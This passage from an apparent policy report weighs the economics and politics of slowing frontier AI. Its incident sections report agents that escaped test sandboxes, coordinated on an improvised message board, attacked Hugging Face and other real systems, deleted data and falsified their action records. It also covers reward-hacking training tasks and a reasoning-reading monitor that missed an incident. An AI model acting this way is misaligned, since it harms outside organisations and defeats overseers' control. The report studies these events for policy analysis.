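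Safety researchers could not usefully spend $300 billion next year, because there are too few of them and many of the problems have to be solved in sequence. Slowing frontier development makes the most economic sense if more money cannot speed up their work much, because slowing may then be the only way to give them enough time. If money could speed the work up, it would be better to spend it first and slow down less.

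### Adopting a risky technology slowly

Acemoglu and Lensman study how quickly an economy should start using a technology that may turn out to be dangerous. Every sector begins with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new one may lead to a disaster, after which some sectors will be unable to switch back. A sector should switch when

extra output now > μ × λ × η × *L*.

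Here μ is the current probability that the technology is the dangerous kind, and λ is the yearly chance of the disaster if it is. If the disaster happens, η is the chance that the sector gets stuck, and *L* is the present value of everything the sector would then lose. In their example μ starts at 20 percent, λ is 5 percent and η is 50 percent, so a sector that switches at once has a 0.5 percent chance of getting stuck in the first year.

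Waiting helps because each year without a disaster is evidence that there won't be one. After 20 such years, μ, the probability that a disaster will happen, falls from 20 percent to about 8 percent. The economy should take about 40 years to adopt AI fully if AI adds 0.6 percentage points to growth, and almost 60 years if it adds 1.8.

Acemoglu and Lensman conclude that a better technology should spread more slowly, because they assume it also does more damage when it goes wrong. By their formula, when AI improves faster, the safest sectors should switch sooner, after about nine years instead of 18, because the potential damage is small compared with what they produce. The most dangerous sectors should wait much longer.

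The periods of 40 and 60 years depend on untested assumptions. One is that a disaster would cost each sector between one and five times its output. Another is that people learn about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. If they instead learn mainly by using it, some early adoption is worthwhile even if it is risky.

A more robust result is that private companies adopt the technology too early, because they take all the profit and bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest banning it in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen and allowing it in the others. The economist Joshua Gans finds that in many scenarios, making companies pay for harm afterwards works better than restricting them in advance. That may be right for ordinary accidents, but a company could not pay for a national catastrophe and would know this beforehand, so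 liability would deter it less.

### Whether the best model makes the strongest economy

Building the best AI models and using AI well are different sources of competitive edge, and a common claim in Washington conflates them. After Amodei called for a slower pace, Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said a moratorium would mean losing the competitive edge to China, according to Global Times' *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*. The Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper, and the Chinese experts it quotes think American companies want everyone else to slow down while they keep going. Claims like Johnson's make advice to adopt AI slowly seem to conflict with staying competitive.

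In Harvard Gazette's *Who’ll win AI race?* (2026), Jason Furman, who chaired President Barack Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, says he thinks having the best model matters a great deal in cybersecurity and military espionage, where second best may not work at all. It also affects the stock-market value of AI companies, and so who becomes very rich. For the economy as a whole, he expects how people use AI in their jobs to matter much more than who has the best model. He compares frontier models to ever-faster cars, where a top speed of 500 miles an hour is important to racing drivers but almost everyone else would be satisfied with 100.

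The political scientist Jeffrey Ding reaches a similar conclusion from history in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that countries become economically dominant by spreading a general-purpose technology through many industries, more than by inventing it or leading in the newest one. Germany led the world in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States overtook everyone because it trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers and used machine tools throughout its factories. In the 1980s Japan's strength in electronics made it seem about to overtake the United States, but American firms then made wider use of computers, and Japan remained behind.

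The RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) summarises how Ding applies this to AI. Countries first sprint to build a sufficiently advanced system, then run a marathon to adopt it and benefit from it over many years. A country could lose the sprint by several months and still win the marathon if it had better-trained workers and firms more willing to adopt AI.

American firms are still far from making full use of existing AI. Jackson cites a 2026 Deloitte survey of companies around the world that already use AI, in which almost a quarter used AI agents at least moderately. Since the survey left out companies that don't use AI, the share among all companies must be lower. Furman says building data centres has greatly increased demand in the economy, but he sees no large effect on productivity yet. If most of the gains from existing models are still to come,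 firms would have plenty to do in putting those models to use while frontier development slowed.

Chinese policy seems to rest on the same idea. Astral Codex Ten describes a plan to spend about ten years catching up in chips. In the meantime, China would accept models one or two years behind American ones but deploy them faster than Americans do, in robots, drones and missile targeting. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) finds that the United States leads in software and commercial products, while China leads in AI that operates in the physical world.

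Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology, therefore thinks the United States should build more power stations, revive its manufacturing and help companies and workers use AI. In a letter quoted in Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, he recalls someone at a San Francisco party telling him not to worry about the future of manufacturing "because AI will solve it for us." The same idea is the serious objection to Ding's theory. Unlike a steam engine, a superintelligent system might be able to train workers, design factories and run them. Diffusion would then depend much more on who had the best system. For AI that can't do these things, the evidence better supports Ding's theory.

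Acemoglu and Lensman's advice also need not conflict much with competitiveness. Their argument for waiting is strongest for power grids and other systems that a country could not easily repair. Most of the gains from adopting AI will probably come from ordinary uses in offices, shops, laboratories and factories, where a firm can switch the system off if it fails. A government could therefore delay the use of AI in systems that are hard to repair and still encourage it nearly everywhere else.

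### Who would pay for a slowdown

A slowdown would cost AI companies the sales they expected from better models. If they all slowed together, none would fall behind the others, but investors might value them less. Furman says their valuations and spending make sense only if a few winners take most of the market, as Google did in search and Meta in social networking. He doubts that this will happen. People joined Facebook because their friends were on it, whereas someone can use Claude while everyone else uses ChatGPT, and can switch easily. Some of the value a slowdown would destroy may therefore disappear anyway.

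Limits on compute would hurt chipmakers and their shareholders more directly. Chipmakers make up 13 percent of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, but analysts expect them to provide more than half of its earnings growth next year, according to Mint's *US officials keen to squeeze China's AI dreams should exercise caution*. Analysts also expect Nvidia's revenue to grow by 73 percent over its next fiscal year. Goldman Sachs has warned, according to Mint, that the index could fall another 19 percent if both profits and share prices returned to their long-term averages.

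The concern in Mint was tighter export controls, not a slowdown. AMD, another American chipmaker, got 22 percent of its 2025 revenue from China. Anyone who favours export controls to protect the American lead has already accepted that chipmakers may lose sales for the sake of security, and would need a different reason to reject compute limits.

Data centre lenders are also exposed. AI Proem's *Virtual Fireside*, a newsletter, estimates that yearly capital spending by the seven largest technology companies is heading towards a trillion dollars, most of it borrowed and much of it dependent on a few AI laboratories as customers. If those laboratories earned less than expected, the trouble could spread to their suppliers and lenders. Furman expects a bear market and real credit problems if AI fails to raise productivity or companies cannot profit from it. He does not expect anything like the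 2008 financial crisis, because the debt is in parts of the financial system that can absorb losses better.

If share prices fell, the country would lose less than shareholders did, because the data centres would still be there and another company could buy them cheaply. But shareholders who felt poorer would spend less, and builders and engineers would lose their jobs. A sudden cut in compute would cost more than a limit announced years ahead, because advance notice would let companies stop ordering chips before they had borrowed to pay for them.

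Most users would lose the least, because they would keep the models they have and wait longer for better ones. Companies that trained fewer new models might have more chips to serve customers, which could bring prices down. Users who need the best models would suffer most, such as researchers at the edge of their fields and people who defend computer systems from attack.

Who would bear the cost of a slowdown depends on how it is designed. If companies kept developing models but released them later, chipmakers would sell as many chips as before and the AI companies would bear most of the cost. Under a cap on compute, chipmakers and data-centre builders would lose orders, while the AI companies would save much of the money they now spend on training.

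### Whether Chinese companies would take the lost sales

Wang notes that Chinese models have found customers abroad. By July 2026, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to models from many companies, were Chinese open-weight models, including the top six. AI Proem attributes this to price, not capability.

Those customers chose a cheaper model while the best American models were on sale, so their choice is weak evidence of what a slowdown would do. Usage also differs from revenue. Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race* reports that American companies earn far more than Chinese ones, which suggests that customers who will pay for quality mostly buy American.

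A slowdown would put those customers at risk. They would have little reason to leave while American models were still the best available, even if new ones came out less often. But if American companies delayed releases so long that a Chinese model became the best on sale, many could leave quickly, because switching is as easy as Furman describes. For the same reason, they would be fairly easy to win back once a better American model appeared.

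Much of the lost revenue would not go to China. An American cloud company can run a Chinese open-weight model on American chips and keep what the customer pays. Some customers would put off buying. Others could not buy Chinese products because their contracts or security rules forbid it.

The damage to exports might be harder to undo after a longer slowdown. If foreign governments and firms spent several years building their systems around Chinese models, they would train their staff on them and might adopt Chinese technical standards. AI Proem expects much of the profit in AI to go to companies that own the customer's data and are part of its daily work, and such companies are hard to replace. Chinese firms would have little time to reach that position during a six-month slowdown, but plenty during a five-year one.

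### What delay could forgo

Furman thinks competition with China is partly a sincere reason for refusing to slow down and partly a convenient excuse. The sincere reason is strongest in computer security. Noah Smith, the economist who writes Noahpinion, imagines China using much better AI to break into American banks and brokerages and wipe out people's savings, with defences too good for the United States to do the same to China. Such an attack would do far more economic damage than some lost sales. This risk is a reason to keep defenders supplied with excellent models and to be wary of any slowdown that would let China get well ahead in hacking.

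Smith also thinks China is more likely to cooperate on safety if the United States is comfortably ahead. He may be right, although Stalin did not cooperate when the United States had a nuclear monopoly. Smith argues for keeping a lead, which the United States could do while slowing down if China also slowed or lost access to American technology.

Medical research is the strongest reason to hurry. Suppose, as Jones does, that AI could halve a death rate of 1 percent a year. In a country of 340 million people, that would postpone 1.7 million deaths every year. Each year of delay would therefore have to reduce the risk of extinction by half a percentage point to save as many lives, on average, as it lost.

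But a superintelligent system would not halve the death rate on the day it was ready, because researchers would still have to run trials, factories would have to make the drugs, and doctors would have to learn how to use them. Many of the gains might also come from narrower systems that design drugs or predict the shapes of proteins, which a slowdown at the frontier need not affect. Hurrying would save more lives if the cures required a general superintelligence, but that is also the kind of system most likely to escape control. Advocates of speed should therefore say which treatments they expect from superintelligence that narrower AI could not provide.

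### Resilience as an economic advantage

Although safety measures can slow growth, Jackson argues that the ability to prevent AI accidents and recover from them can also make a country richer than its rivals. He expects damaging incidents to become normal, because firms are connecting unpredictable AI systems to networks that are already too complicated for anyone to understand fully. He cites cases in which AI agents leaked private information or deleted a company's code. In the Deloitte survey, only one in five firms said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

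A country's net gain from AI is the benefit minus the damage. Suppose one country adopts AI early and earns $100 billion a year from it, but loses $40 billion to accidents, fraud and failures. Another adopts it more carefully, earns $80 billion and loses $10 billion. The more careful country gains $10 billion more each year, and the difference accumulates. Jackson thinks that in many plausible futures, even a modest advantage of this kind would let the second country to build advanced AI overtake the first.

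He uses hypothetical scenarios, and nobody has yet measured how much national income AI incidents destroy. If the damage stays small compared with the benefits, the faster adopter will still win. His argument is also more about using AI than about building it, since resilience would not protect a country from a superintelligence that nobody could stop. It applies best to the years before such a system exists, when firms will have to decide whether to trust AI agents with important work. Insurance, backup systems, trained staff and prompt reporting of accidents would all make that decision easier, and the United States could pay for them without waiting for an agreement with China.

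## What the incidents and pauses of 2026 showed

In 2026, companies building frontier models had some of the accidents Jackson expects AI agents to cause. Their agents broke into other organisations' computers during safety tests, and OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped part of their work afterwards. These events are useful evidence about what happens when companies develop AI quickly, although outsiders know about them mostly from the companies themselves.

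### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It ran tens of thousands of agents, copies of a model that carry out tasks by themselves, on a set of exercises called ExploitGym. An agent passes an exercise by breaking into a piece of software and retrieving a hidden string of characters. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses in its products. It intended each agent to work alone and without internet access.

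The agents found ways onto the internet and began to work together. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had improvised inside OpenAI's network. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of its software.

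Many of these agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 exercises had never been solved by any of the company's models, and that these made up 93 percent of the exercises discussed on the message board. The agents had already worked out how to produce the hidden strings without solving the exercises, but they believed an automated grader would read the record of their work and reject answers obtained that way. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI's grader did not check how answers were obtained, so the agents could have passed by submitting the ones they already had.

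Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and refused to join. Others had doubts but went ahead once another agent, which had no authority to do so, gave them permission on the message board. Agents also studied how to falsify the records of their own actions, and METR found small falsifications in about 7 percent of the records it evaluated.

OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using an earlier message board and noticed forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, which investigators traced to an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that the run could continue. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed an internal service. OpenAI closed the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on 7 July, and the agents had a new message board the next day.

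Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI's security team noticed suspicious activity three days later. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), the company found out when it asked for some credentials its agents had taken to be revoked and learned that they already had been.

### The breaches at Anthropic and other companies

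OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July it announced three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems, and in August it found a fourth from January. All four happened during hacking tests built by the same outside partner. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but an error had left the connection open.

One model, Claude Opus 4.7, attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, copied user data in bulk and deleted records. Another, Claude Mythos 5, published malicious software in a public code library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

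Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they thought the internet was simulated. It withdrew that claim in a later assessment. Its researchers reran Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident and changed the evidence it saw. Making it clearer that the internet was real had little effect until the evidence was unambiguous, at which point the model stopped. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue, and had been willing to cause harm to finish its task.

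Google and Meta had similar incidents. Along with Anthropic and OpenAI, they gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a report on 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* says these included escapes from test environments, invented results and attempts to cover up what the agents had done.

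### Faulty tests, misaligned behaviour and haste

Faulty tests made the incidents possible. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. OpenAI later found that running its models with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT could make attacks on infrastructure more than a hundred times rarer. It also says the monitoring it had in place by August would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

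But a faulty test does not explain why an agent kept attacking a company it knew was real. That is misaligned behaviour, and setting up every test correctly would not fix it. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation, the model did something severely harmful about 80 percent of the time. Two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time, which is better but still worrying.

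Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) provides the best evidence about haste. By spring 2026, the company was producing reinforcement learning tasks faster than it could check them. Some of these tasks could be solved by cheating, and some only by cheating, so a model trained on them learns that cheating is rewarded. When Anthropic stopped to check, it found faults in more than 10 percent of the tasks in use.

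Anthropic then studied what such faults can cause. It trained a model on 80 real tasks that models had cheated on or could cheat on, then tested it in simulations based partly on the summer's incidents. The model broke out of its simulated test environment and attacked simulated outside companies. Anthropic's released models did not behave as badly in the same simulations.

This makes it plausible that haste contributed to the incidents, because a company in a hurry lets more faulty tasks through. It doesn't prove it, because the experiment used a high concentration of bad tasks, and Anthropic could not find a single cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, which did not become more common as training went on. But at OpenAI, complex cheating did become more common during one of the training runs behind the model that led the attack.

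OpenAI's decision to resume testing three days after the crash also looks hasty, but poor communication explains it at least as well as hurry does. The managers responsible for the response did not know the message board existed or understand why it mattered, even though another team had seen it in May.

Other failures had no obvious connection to speed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to stop models from helping to build biological weapons were missing from those chats for eleven months.

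Independent investigators have not determined how much haste mattered. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at the week of 7 to 13 July. OpenAI set the investigation's scope, which excluded the earlier incidents in training and the company's own response. METR acknowledges that it made some drafting choices partly to keep companies willing to invite investigators, but it stands by its conclusions.

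### What the companies paused

OpenAI said it slowed down in August because of the Hugging Face breach and because it thought Astra, a model it was preparing to release, might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human help. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first time a frontier company had publicly slowed a model because of its hacking ability.

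The table lists the main pauses described in Anthropic's August account, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

| Company | Trigger | What stopped | For how long | What resumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | More faulty training tasks than staff could fix | All changes to its training tasks | About a month | Repaired tasks that passed a new review |
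| OpenAI, summer | Hugging Face breach and signs of Astra's hacking ability | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Smaller runs under stricter controls |
| OpenAI, summer | The same | The largest planned training run | Until 28 August | That run, though some small experiments stayed on hold |
| Anthropic, summer | Its models' breaches | Higher-risk training tasks for unreleased models | Several weeks | Most reinforcement learning by 31 August |
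| Anthropic, summer | Its models' breaches | Outside hacking tests of unreleased models | Less than five weeks | Tests by partners who accepted new rules |

None of these pauses stopped a whole company. OpenAI continued other research and product work, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Anthropic said in mid-August that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed its own safeguards, and two weeks later disclosed that it had paused part of their training. The two statements are compatible, but they show that "pause" can refer to a wide range of actions.

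As a precaution, OpenAI now requires automated monitoring whenever its stronger models use tools in training or testing. It estimates that this adds about 20 percent to the compute used to run the monitored models. Because the increase applies to only part of the company's computing, it would slow development by much less than 20 percent.

OpenAI paused again in September and shelved another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Shelving a model costs a company more than delaying a training run by two weeks, because the company has already paid to develop the model and gets no sales from it.

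### Whether the companies lost ground

OpenAI said its precautions had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but customers would hardly have noticed. On 3 September it released GPT-6 Astra, which its *Safety overview* (2026) described as its most capable broadly available model. On 22 September it extended Astra's safety documentation to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

These dates understate the effect of pausing. OpenAI held back a large training run for future versions of Astra, so any delay would show up in later releases. Companies also hold finished models in reserve and can keep releasing them for a while after training stops.

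Anthropic's progress seems to have sped up. From mid-August to late October, METR studied how much AI was accelerating the company's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8. Three unreleased models finished training between July and October, the period in which Anthropic paused its higher-risk tasks.

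METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. Employees who used the best internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. If they were right, most of that gain did not lead to faster progress, so such estimates are a poor guide to how fast a company is progressing.

Capability rankings show no sign that China overtook either company. A comparison that Tom's Hardware reported after the summer pauses still put Anthropic well ahead of the best Chinese model. Revenue is a poor test of such short pauses, because customers pay for models already on sale. The pauses did not seem to put investors off. In November Anthropic was preparing a public share sale that could be the largest ever, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

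The two-week pause was too short to show whether the United States could slow down without Chinese companies catching up. Two weeks is about a fifteenth of a seven-month lead, and the companies stopped only some of their training. A national slowdown might last a year and cover every American company. No company would lose customers to an American rival that kept going, but Chinese companies would have much longer to catch up.

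A pause also delays more progress when research is moving faster. If Anthropic really is making progress at almost twice its earlier speed, a two-week pause now delays nearly as much progress as a month's pause would have in early 2025. The pauses of 2026 may therefore have delayed less progress than similar pauses would later.

The 2026 pauses show that a frontier company can stop its most dangerous work for a few weeks, fix some problems and resume without obvious commercial damage. That counts against the claim that any pause would be ruinous.

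### How competition affects safety promises

In February 2026 Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause. This is the most direct evidence that competition weakens safety commitments, because Anthropic had long presented itself as more cautious than OpenAI. A company's promise to stop on its own is hard to keep if rivals would slow down only partly, as in Gan's model.

Anthropic still stopped some of its work in April and August, so weakening the pledge did not end its caution. But both times it decided for itself what to stop and when to resume. A binding pledge matters most when stopping would be expensive, and these pauses were not expensive enough to show what the company would do in that case.

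Both companies were preparing to go public when they announced their pauses in August. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, says how long their efforts last will depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for a company to verify that its models are aligned. He also thinks more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if it had not paused. Competition for staff can therefore push a company towards safety, at least while many of the people it needs are worried.

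Competition also limits what outsiders can check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the removal in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. The second reason is a real safety concern, but it would matter much less if the companies were not racing.

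The findings METR could publish raise doubts about how firmly Anthropic applies its own policy. The company's August risk report covered the models it had in mid-July. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold. METR researcher Ajeya Cotra went further in a comment quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writing that the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed. McCandlish promised a report on where the company stands.

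METR was studying Anthropic when Amodei published his call for a slower pace. A company could sincerely want a common limit and still speed up because it expects to gain little by slowing alone, even though this looks hypocritical. Its response to a law that applied to every American company would be better evidence of its sincerity than its behaviour without such a law.

### Whether the companies corrected themselves

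The companies investigated the incidents, published embarrassing details and changed how they work. Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million records and found no further incident as serious as the first four. OpenAI built a test that tempted agents to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing their exercises. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the Hugging Face breach, tried to do so in 56 percent of trials when run without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did.

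That result comes from OpenAI's own test, which it designed around an incident it already understood, and the next incident may look different. Anthropic admits that its pre-release tests gave no warning of misbehaviour as severe as Mythos 5's.

The companies were also slow to notice the incidents. In a letter to Amodei, Casar (2026), a member of Congress, pointed out that Anthropic started its search two days after OpenAI's disclosure. He saw nothing to suggest that the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The January breach went unnoticed for about seven months. The companies were therefore better at fixing problems than at detecting them, and fixes would come too late if a system did irreversible damage before anyone noticed.

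None of these models was a superintelligence, and the damage was limited. The agents that attacked Hugging Face interfered with one another and misunderstood how their work would be graded. A Hugging Face employee quoted by Fortune (2026) said the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things". Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. The incidents therefore cannot show how likely people are to lose control of a superintelligence.

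The incidents do reveal a weakness in the methods companies would rely on to prevent it. Much of today's monitoring works by reading the reasoning that a model writes down. When Anthropic ran one such monitor on the Mythos 5 incident, it missed the problem because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. Other safeguards would have caught the model. But a more capable system would probably be more persuasive, and companies would need to fix this weakness before they built one. An investigator of the Hugging Face breach wrote in Planned Obsolescence that the breach was a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

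OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach similar abilities soon. If it is right, agents like these would appear elsewhere even if the United States slowed down, and hospitals, banks and power companies would need better defences either way. A slowdown would still affect how soon anyone built something much more capable, and how much of 2026's repair work the companies had finished by then.

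## What crisis exercises and opinion surveys show

The incidents of 2026 tested companies, but no government has yet had to decide in a crisis whether to race for superintelligence, so researchers have asked officials and experts to act out such a crisis. Pollsters have asked AI researchers how likely a catastrophe is and the public how fast AI should advance.

### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game in which teams play the American and Chinese governments and at least two AI companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Most had 8 to 12 players. A game takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025).

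Each turn represents two years. A team chooses two policies and decides how to spend its research effort, and it may keep either decision secret. All the teams commit before learning what the others have done, and then a facilitator works out the results. When a team deploys the most advanced AI in the game, which is roughly AGI, a dice roll helps decide whether it is safe.

Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop this AI jointly. The facilitator then privately asked each team whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with a lot of research capacity cheated. Cheating was harder when teams had put more effort into verification.

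In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader, often by hacking, to stop it from finishing. Katzke and Futerman predicted preventive attacks like these by reasoning about incentives. In about a third of the most recent games, China invaded Taiwan and took over its chip factories. A few games ended in the use of nuclear weapons.

In almost every game, the facilitator asked the team that was about to deploy the most advanced AI whether it wanted to wait because of safety concerns, and no team ever did. In at least 25 of the games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to, so ignorance doesn't explain this. Some teams did pause before anyone had reached AGI, and those games often ended better.

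This result counts against the plan to build a lead and then use it to work on safety. But a player has less reason to be careful than a president does, because a bad roll kills nobody, the game is nearly over, and the rules reward winning. The result is a good reason to write the conditions for stopping into law beforehand, but we can't infer from it how likely a real government would be to stop.

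### How the designers' assumptions shape the game

Some of what happens in Intelligence Rising follows from its rules. The designers made companies race ahead unless governments act early, which helps explain why governments in the game usually respond too late. They also made AI progress faster than they expected it to be in reality, to get players to take rapid change seriously. The benefit of pausing depends partly on how much facilitators let safety work improve the odds of a good outcome.

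The players' own choices are more informative, because the rules allowed cheating and attacks without requiring them. But the evidence is limited, because it comes from the recollections of three facilitators who also designed the game and wrote the paper. They had filled in reports on only 17 of the 43 games, so the agreements can't be counted much more precisely than "a few". Many players came from groups already worried about AI, and all five conference games were held at effective altruism gatherings, where that worry is common.

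Players acting as China took safety at least as seriously as those acting as the United States, and their policies were steadier. However, most players were American or European, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues say many were more comfortable in Western roles. The China players' behaviour therefore shows how Westerners interested in AI imagine the Chinese government would act, which may be quite different from what it would do.

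Over the four years, the facilitators themselves became more worried about war and more willing to accept a Chinese victory if an agreement protected the independence of Western countries. They think each side would need the other to promise to respect its independence, but they do not know how to stop the winner from breaking that promise.

### RAND's crisis meetings

RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises are shorter and involve more people with government experience. In each session, 10 to 16 participants spend two hours playing the president's senior security advisers in a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, and nobody plays China. When RAND published its first report on the series in October 2025, Rich Girven counted 52 sessions across nine scenarios. The total is now in the hundreds, according to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*.

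The scenario closest to the American decision is Two Moonshots, which RAND ran six times. Participants first learn that China has begun a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company claims to have reached AGI already and asks the government for help (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*).

Participants disagreed about what to do, depending on what they feared. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American work or hinder China's. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing. People who expected AGI to give a lasting advantage to whoever had it first wanted a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's usual procedures.

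This fits the game theorists' models, but the exercise also shows that experienced people given the same briefing may still disagree about how large the prize and the danger are. It also suggests that the government should work out in advance how to check a company's claim to have reached AGI, because advisers would have very little time to do so in a crisis.

A second scenario, Robot Insurgency, begins with a huge cyberattack that has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later the advisers learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried it out. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four sessions held in 2025. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former officials and the rest were analysts at RAND or elsewhere.

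Participants considered two incompatible responses before they knew who was responsible. They would treat an attack by China as an act of war and prepare to prevent Chinese action in places such as the Taiwan Strait. But if a rogue AI was responsible, they would need China's help immediately to lock down networks. A government that guessed wrong might threaten the country whose help it needed most. OpenAI's slowness to recognise its own agents in the Hugging Face breach shows how easily a government could make this mistake.

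The Robot Insurgency exercise cannot show how likely a rogue AI is, because its designers wrote one into the scenario. RAND funded the work partly with gifts from donors such as Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, who have long funded work on the dangers of AI. RAND says donors have no influence over its findings. Girven describes the purpose of the series as "not prediction but preparedness", and it is best judged by that standard.

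RAND has also used the format for crises that do not involve a race. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers a biological threat. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in which senior German, Dutch and French officials responded to criminals using a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks.

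### What AI researchers expect

Surveys of researchers have found substantial concern for more than a decade. Roussel and colleagues cite an early one in which respondents put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31 percent. The largest is the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. About 15 percent of those invited took part.

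That survey asked different groups slightly different questions. In one group, the median researcher gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median was 10 percent when the question specified that people's inability to control AI would be the cause. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause such a disaster, so the second figure should not be higher than the first, and the doubling seems to come from the wording alone.

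Individual answers also varied widely. The mean answer to the first question was about 16 percent, three times the median, because a minority gave very high numbers. Depending on the question, 38 to 51 percent of researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

Estimates this far apart can lead to opposite policy conclusions. With risk aversion at 2, the median researcher's risk estimate is about the highest at which faster growth alone would justify developing AI in Jones's model. The mean estimate is well above that limit, but below the limit that applies if AI also halves the death rate.

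In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI specialists gave a median 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while forecasters with strong records on other questions gave 0.38 percent. The two groups exchanged arguments for months, but their estimates hardly converged. Specialists know more about the technology, but people who expect AI to be powerful and dangerous may also be more likely to specialise in it.

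In a more recent survey of researchers, published in March 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a professional body, 77 percent put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of pursuing AGI directly, but 70 percent opposed halting AGI research until such systems could be fully controlled. Full control is a demanding condition, so some who opposed a halt might accept a slower pace or a shorter pause. These answers, like the earlier estimates, came before the incidents of 2026, which may have changed some minds.

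### What Americans say

The American public is more cautious. In a February 2026 Pew survey, 63 percent said AI was advancing too quickly and 2 percent said too slowly. Pew does not campaign on AI policy, and its question did not mention China.

An October 2025 Yahoo News/YouGov poll found that 53 percent of respondents thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would someday destroy humanity. Roussel and colleagues cite a 2023 YouGov poll in which 43 percent were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause extinction. One poll measured perceived likelihood and the other measured concern, so the higher figure in 2025 does not establish a trend.

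In polling by the Future of Life Institute, 64 percent of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The institute had an interest in the result because it published the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for this restriction. Roussel and colleagues say a Reuters/Ipsos poll supports the finding. But people can agree that superintelligence should be safe first without having considered what the United States should do if China went ahead.

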